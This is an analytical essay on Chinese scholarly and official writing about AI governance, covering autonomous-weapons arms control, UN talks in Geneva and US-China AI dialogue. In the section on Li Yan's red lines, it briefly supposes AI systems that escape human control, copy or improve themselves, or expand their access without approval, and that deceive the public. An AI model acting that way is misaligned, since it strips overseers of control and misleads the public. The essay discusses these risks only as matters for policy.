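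They support arms control for both new and old weapons, with explicit treaties and strong enforcement. They reason that today's powers can reach agreements because Washington and Moscow did so at the height of the Cold War. But those agreements mostly concerned missiles, silos and submarines, which satellites could count. Whether a drone attacks on its own depends on its software, and an outsider may not be able to tell even after an attack. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Turkish Kargu-2 drones that, according to a UN panel, had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator pushed a button, and it is still hard to establish which account is right.

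Feng and Chen's own argument raises a further difficulty. If the first country to make a breakthrough gains a decisive advantage, a country that expects to be first has little reason to sign an agreement. They concede that the great powers have shown little enthusiasm for controlling autonomous weapons, and they do not exempt China. Citing an article by Liu Yangyue in another journal, they predict no real progress on controlling them in the foreseeable future and consider non-binding norms more likely. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 on such weapons are an example of such norms.

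Feng and Chen's historical parallel is weaker. They say treaties between the world wars, such as the Washington naval treaty of 1922 and the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, failed because they were too general and lacked force. This is a fair criticism of the pact, which simply renounced war, but the naval treaty set exact tonnages for each country's battleships, and Japan still gave notice and left. Clear terms are evidently not enough if a country can withdraw, and Feng and Chen do not say what would prevent that. They also credit a warning about an AI arms race to Peter Singer, the Princeton bioethicist, but they have probably confused him with Peter W. Singer, an American writer on robotic warfare.

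### What Feng and Chen ask of China

None of the advice to China is about AI in particular. Feng and Chen want China to disclose more about its strategy, spending, forces and equipment as it modernises. They call some Western complaints about Chinese secrecy baseless but think China should take them seriously, since a misjudgement between great powers could be catastrophic. Their model is the Helsinki agreement of 1975, under which the Cold War blocs gave each other notice of major military exercises. Of their proposals, disclosure is the most useful for AI, because nobody can see a weapon's software from outside and other governments would have to rely on what China told them or allowed them to test.

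They also argue at length against a military alliance with Russia, which the former CICIR scholar Yan Xuetong had proposed. They say an alliance would drag China into Russia's quarrels with the West, and that Russia's history shows it is not a dependable ally. Refusing alliances was already official policy, but officials did not criticize Russia in this way. The rest of the advice stays close to approved language. China should defend its core interests while accepting more international responsibility, and it should put its "new security concept" of common and cooperative security into practice.

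### Xu Nengwu and lethal autonomous weapons

A few months earlier, in issue 7 of 2018, the journal had printed an article by Xu Nengwu and Ge Hongchang whose title means "Lethal autonomous weapons systems and reflections on arms control". These weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) cite the article as a representative Chinese work on the subject in their review of *Army of None*, a book by the American analyst Paul Scharre. Both reviewers were at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, and Long soon became Xu's co-author, so their praise is weak evidence of the article's wider reputation.

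In a 2020 article in a different journal, Long and Xu urged China to take part in arms control talks, prepare for the talks to fail, and speed up its own AI work through cooperation between civilian companies and the military. Speeding up AI work can be compatible with joining the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles through years of talks about limiting them, and a government with nothing to give up has little to bargain with. Preparing for the talks to fail is also prudent when a single country can block a decision.

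Whether the recommendations conflict in practice depends mainly on what a treaty would ban. China could develop nearly everything it wanted under a narrow ban and still be a sincere party to the treaty. But under a broad ban on weapons that pick their own targets, some of the accelerated work would be on weapons that China was offering to prohibit, and with each year of that work China would have more to give up by signing. Cooperation between companies and the military would also make it hard for inspectors to separate forbidden research from ordinary commercial work on drones or image recognition.

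Bode and colleagues give another reason to think that building weapons during arms control talks has drawbacks. They argue that armed forces set the rules of acceptable conduct through the weapons they design and use, whatever diplomats agree. In air defence, for example, operators often have only a few moments to veto an attack that the machine has prepared, and this limited form of human control has become normal without anyone deciding that it should. If that is right, the weapons that China, the United States and Russia field during the talks will change what the talks can achieve. China could still take some precautions, such as building defences against drone swarms or setting strict rules on who in its own forces must approve an attack, without making a treaty any harder to reach.

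### China's position at the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On paper, China's position goes further than the American or Russian one. Bode and colleagues describe it as "qualified" support for a legal ban, with a narrow definition of what it would cover.

The definition dates from a position paper that China submitted in April 2018. It gives lethal autonomous weapons five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes or controls them at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. That month, China's delegation said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it did not propose banning their development. If a weapon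 must have all five features, the ban would cover almost nothing a competent army would want, because commanders need to be able to stop their weapons. A drone that finds and attacks its own targets would remain legal as long as its operator could call it back.

Under this definition, China could follow all of Long and Xu's advice without contradiction. Feng and Chen's proposal becomes the more demanding one, because they wanted binding treaties on new weapons generally and asked China to be more open about what it builds. They did not mention the position China had taken at the talks eight months earlier.

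Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the talks' agenda on the opening day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". In Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. They gave themselves until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There was still no binding rule eight years after Feng and Chen's forecast.

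China was not among the main objectors. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting, puts China with Iran and the European and NATO states that supported or would accept a new protocol. That willingness evidently covered a wide range of commitments, some of them weak, since the same summary names Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law. American officials also said that Xi and Trump had discussed human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had made the much smaller promise that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

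China risks little by supporting a treaty as long as Russia blocks one. Its support may be sincere, but it has not yet been tested. That would happen if states began to draft a protocol and had to choose between China's five-feature definition and one that covered the drones already in use.

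## Articles on AI governance and national security

The weapons talks in Geneva are part of a wider argument about who should write the rules for AI. The journal has published little on that argument. Its clearest contribution is Zhao Shenhong's *The Dilemma and Solution of Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), a 22-page article in issue 4 of the Chinese edition. Zhao is from outside CICIR and works at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. CICIR's own specialists have published much of their writing on AI governance elsewhere.

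### Zhao Shenhong on the failures of AI governance

According to the abstract, Zhao thinks international mechanisms for governing AI are taking shape, but laws are incomplete, regulators are weak and multilateral bodies share no common framework. Zhao says these problems exist because the major countries' policies differ widely, the United States and other Western countries practise "camp-based confrontation" (阵营化对抗), and industry organisations fail to coordinate. Zhao expects domestic politics, quarrels between the major countries and commercial interests to cause further trouble.

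All of these are obstacles to governing AI. The abstract mentions no dangers from AI itself, such as cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. It blames only the West by name, though the other causes could apply to any large country, including China.

The charge of forming camps is partly fair. The G7 countries wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 without China. But Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, and China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration. American chip controls are better evidence of confrontation, although they restrict trade and do not stop China from helping to write rules.

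Zhao advises "the international community", not China in particular, to practise multilateralism, follow "technological-social standards" and avoid simply copying existing mechanisms. The abstract names no institution to take the lead. In Chinese official usage, multilateralism normally puts the United Nations at the centre. In November 2024, CICIR and other organisations published China Daily's *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), which likewise credits the UN with a "major leading role".

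The warning about copying may refer to the popular 2023 idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, though this is a guess. If so, the warning is reasonable, because nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, whereas a trained AI model is a set of files that any holder can duplicate. Anyone who rejects the nuclear model still needs another way to check that countries keep their promises, and standards alone do not provide one.

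### Development and security together

Han Liqun and Huang Zheng wrote about development and security for the English edition of *Contemporary International Relations* after the Central Committee's July 2024 plenum. The doctrine behind much Chinese writing on AI is clearer in their article, although its abstract does not mention AI. They credit the party with a growing capacity "to enhance security through development and ensure development through security". They also pair political security with economic security, and keeping the initiative in development with preparing for danger.

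The first half of their formula implies that a country can become insecure by falling behind in AI. If it depends on foreign chips or models, a rival can cut it off, even if all its AI systems work perfectly. The second half covers unsafe systems. A chatbot that leaks state data, or software that helps criminals shut down a port, threatens the growth that AI was supposed to bring.

Chinese leaders call for both developing AI and regulating it. The plenum called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Li Shenglong's *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* reports that Xi told officials at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025 to "face up to gaps, redouble efforts" in AI and to improve its regulation. American officials also treat losing the lead in AI as a threat to national security, and they defend chip controls with much the same reasoning.

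The formula helps much less when the two aims conflict. Suppose a Chinese company has a strong new model that needs three more months of safety tests, while an American competitor is about to release one. An immediate release would reduce the risk of falling behind but increase the risk of deploying an unsafe system. Han and Huang describe the two aims as a "dialectical unity", which gives a regulator no way to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. An official could use the phrase to defend either decision. Articles of this kind therefore explain the vocabulary of Chinese AI policy well but are a poor basis for predicting the policy.

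Yang Mingjie of CICIR directly connected the doctrine of holistic national security to AI in another journal, *World Economics and Politics*. NAPSTIC lists the piece in issue 3 of 2024, among six short contributions for the doctrine's tenth anniversary. Its title refers to the doctrine's "theoretical contribution" as seen through AI governance, so the piece appears to use AI to illustrate the doctrine's merits.

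Fu Xiaoqiang's lead article in English issue 6 of 2025 also explains an official text, the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in September 2025. The article's title presents the initiative as a Chinese plan for a fairer system. The initiative covers world governance in general and is separate from the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Fu's title does not mention AI, but the government's concept paper lists it among the fields with gaps in governance, so the 22-page article may well discuss it.

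### Li Yan on security capacity

Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, has written more directly about what the state should do. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2024), she separates the problem of recognising why and how AI affects national security, which she calls the "sense of security" (安全感), from the problem of building the capacity to protect national security in the field of AI, which she calls 安全化. According to the abstract, she thinks practical work has begun but researchers have not yet given it a useful framework.

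The English abstract translates 安全化 as "securitization", which could mislead a foreign reader. Scholars of international relations generally use that word for the political act of presenting an issue as a threat to justify exceptional measures. An article on European migration policy, in the same issue of the journal as Han and Huang's, uses it in roughly that sense. But Li Yan is writing about design, control and the ability to act. Her concern is closer to whether a government has competent testers and a working emergency plan than to whether politicians have exaggerated a danger.

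Her distinction is useful because the first step, declaring that AI matters to national security, is much easier, and nearly every government now does it. Capacity is also easier for an outsider to assess, at least in principle, by looking at staff, laboratories and powers to stop a release. But the abstract includes no such measures, and the article appeared in a technical journal published by a research institute of a state-owned electronics group.

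### Li Yan's red lines

Her fullest statement on AI risk was published in English in June 2026, in the first issue of a serial from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. In *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that demand for governance has outgrown supply. Most existing agreements are voluntary, countries have no joint system for responding to new threats, rule-making takes years while models change within months, and rich countries and large companies dominate the process.

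She attributes the gap to the technology, to the general difficulty of regulating inventions and to great-power rivalry. She explains the second cause with the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody can foresee its effects well enough to regulate it, and by the time the effects are obvious, society depends on the technology and it is hard to change. She argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it spreads quickly and some mistakes cannot be undone.

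Her account of rivalry is much milder than Zhao's. She criticises "certain countries" for wanting to preserve their dominance. She says that putting national security first is legitimate, but that interpreting security too broadly and using it for political ends splits supply chains and technical standards. Her example is the Pentagon's decision in 2026 to put the AI company Anthropic on a restricted list after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. She does not ask whether a Chinese company could refuse its own government in the same way, or apply her warning to China's own very broad doctrine of holistic national security.

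The most specific part of the article concerns extreme risks, among which she includes human extinction. She wants governments to set two thresholds:

| Threshold | What would trigger it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Abnormal capabilities or behaviour that oversteps set limits | Full assessment, closer monitoring and restricted use |
| Red line | A credible path to mass deaths, social collapse, paralysed infrastructure or a threat to human existence | Immediate halt to research and deployment, with outside verification |

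Li Yan adds that AI must not carry out lethal attacks without human supervision, launch large destructive cyberattacks on its own, help anyone make dangerous biological agents, or deceive the public on a large scale for political ends. It must also not copy itself, improve itself or expand its own access across computer systems without human approval. Her rule on weapons is stricter than the narrow definition China gave the UN in 2018, because she wants a human to keep the final decision.

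This goes well beyond standard appeals for "AI for good", since an automatic halt to research would bind Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. But Li Yan leaves out the hardest parts. Someone has to decide that a model has crossed a line, and the developer will usually know the most about the model and have the strongest reason to deny that it has. She asks for third-party verification but does not say who the third party would be, or what would happen to a country that continued its research.

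Li Yan's political strategy also fits awkwardly with these rules. She wants countries to lower their expectations and start with matters they largely agree on, such as model testing and deepfake detection. She includes human oversight of autonomous weapons among these, despite the slow progress in Geneva. A "core governance circle" of like-minded countries would then set an example and attract others. Western governments could describe the G7 the same way, and Zhao would presumably call it a camp. Li Yan might answer that her circle would be open to newcomers and would leave the UN in charge, but this would be convincing only if the first members let later ones change the rules.

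### What the authors tell foreign readers

CICIR authors' articles do not divide neatly into ones about cooperation and shared risk for foreign readers and ones about rivalry for Chinese readers.

Li Yan's red lines do appear in English, in a serial that aims for international dialogue. Her English commentary for the website China-US Focus, *America's Genesis Mission* (December 2025), is almost entirely about competition. It discusses President Trump's order to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and automated laboratories for AI research. The US government had compared the programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Li replies that the bomb was a single engineering goal that a secret wartime programme could reach, while AI advances through many companies and countries at once. She also expects research cuts, a strained power grid and disputes over data to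 hold the Genesis Mission back.

She is right that AI has no single finish line, but her reading of the order is careless. She writes that it names no country, and two paragraphs later that it acknowledges American science lags behind China's. She also calls the contest a "protracted war", and does not mention accidents, misuse or joint safety work. Her comments in the party press are sharper. People's Daily's *AI for good* quotes her as calling talk of a "China threat" in AI a tactic that some Americans often use. (A Li Yan who directs the CICIR president's office also writes for China-US Focus and may be a different person.)

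Two articles that Li Zheng, who was relatively sympathetic to American worries when explaining technology decoupling, wrote at about the same time allow a closer comparison. The one for foreigners appeared on China-US Focus on 9 January 2024. Li wrote that nobody could risk falling behind in AI, so countries ranked its risks below its benefits. Because they would be reluctant to accept rules as binding as those on climate change and cybercrime, Li argued, other countries would not press Washington and Beijing very hard to cooperate. The comparison overstates how binding climate rules are, since countries set their own emissions targets under the Paris Agreement and face no penalty for missing them.

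About a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, presumably the same Li Zheng had written an article for Chinese readers on Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times*. Its title is about competition, but it opens with the dangers of AI. Li Zheng describes fears that AI will disrupt social order, its use by cybercriminals, and leading scientists' calls to pause the training of more advanced systems. Li Zheng adds that some scientists think restraining the technology is "just a myth". Chinese readers got at least as much about risk here as foreign readers did.

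The subject of an article seems to affect its framing more than its audience does. Li Yan writes about shared danger when her topic is global governance, and about rivalry when it is an American programme. However, a handful of articles is too few to rule out that audience matters, and *People's Daily* journalists chose which of her remarks to print. A better test would compare what one author wrote on one topic, in the same month, in both languages.

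### Before and after the official acts

The Chinese government set out its general position before any of these articles on AI appeared. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing (China Social Science Network, *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance*, 2024). In it, the government called for human control of AI and risk-based testing, objected to exclusive blocs, and supported talks within the UN about a new international institution.

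| Text | Earlier official act | Relation to that act |
|---|---|---|
| Li Zheng, January 2024 | Xi–Biden agreement on AI talks, November 2023 | Doubts that strong pressure to cooperate will follow |
| Zhao, issue 4 of 2024 | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Repeats the complaint about blocs |
| Han and Huang, after July 2024 | Central Committee plenum, July 2024 | Expounds party doctrine |
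| Fu, issue 6 of 2025 | Global Governance Initiative, September 2025 | Expounds the proposal |
| Li Yan, June 2026 | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Summarises it and adds red lines |

Li Yan's proposal for mandatory halts is the best candidate for an idea ahead of official policy, because the 2023 initiative contains nothing as specific. It is too early to know whether Beijing will adopt her proposal. She mentions the annual Shanghai conference where Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but not the organization itself.

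Talks with Washington began before the announcement of May 2026. Xi and Biden agreed on 15 November 2023 to set them up, according to an article that CSIS translated, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, as Sun Chenghao of CISS notes. Li Zheng, writing between those two dates, was judging the prospects of a channel that had been agreed but not yet used. By late 2024, some openly doubted its value because American technology restrictions had continued.

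China and the United States described their new agreement differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that Xi and Trump had agreed to official talks, and quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman on promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower purpose. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes him on a "protocol" to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The White House had not formally announced the talks when Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* appeared, though Trump had confirmed on Fox News that he and Xi discussed AI.

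Li Zheng had considered pressure from other countries, but Bessent's reason was a danger that both governments face. An agreement to talk does not establish binding rules, so Li Zheng's doubts about such rules still stand. The explanation for a domestic audience followed in June, when *People's Daily* called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, as Karen Tian reported in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. Li Yan's article, published the same month, does not mention the agreement, and she had probably written most of it earlier. The small bilateral projects she suggests on testing and information sharing would suit the talks, but Geneva had already set a precedent.

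Bessent's protocol would raise a difficulty for China that none of these authors discusses. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so criminals can download them too. In December 2025 Li Yan credited open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen with putting China at the forefront of AI. Six months later she listed malicious fine-tuning (retraining a model for harmful purposes) among the dangers that countries are poorly prepared for. Her red line would require a developer to stop deploying a dangerous model, but the developer could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.
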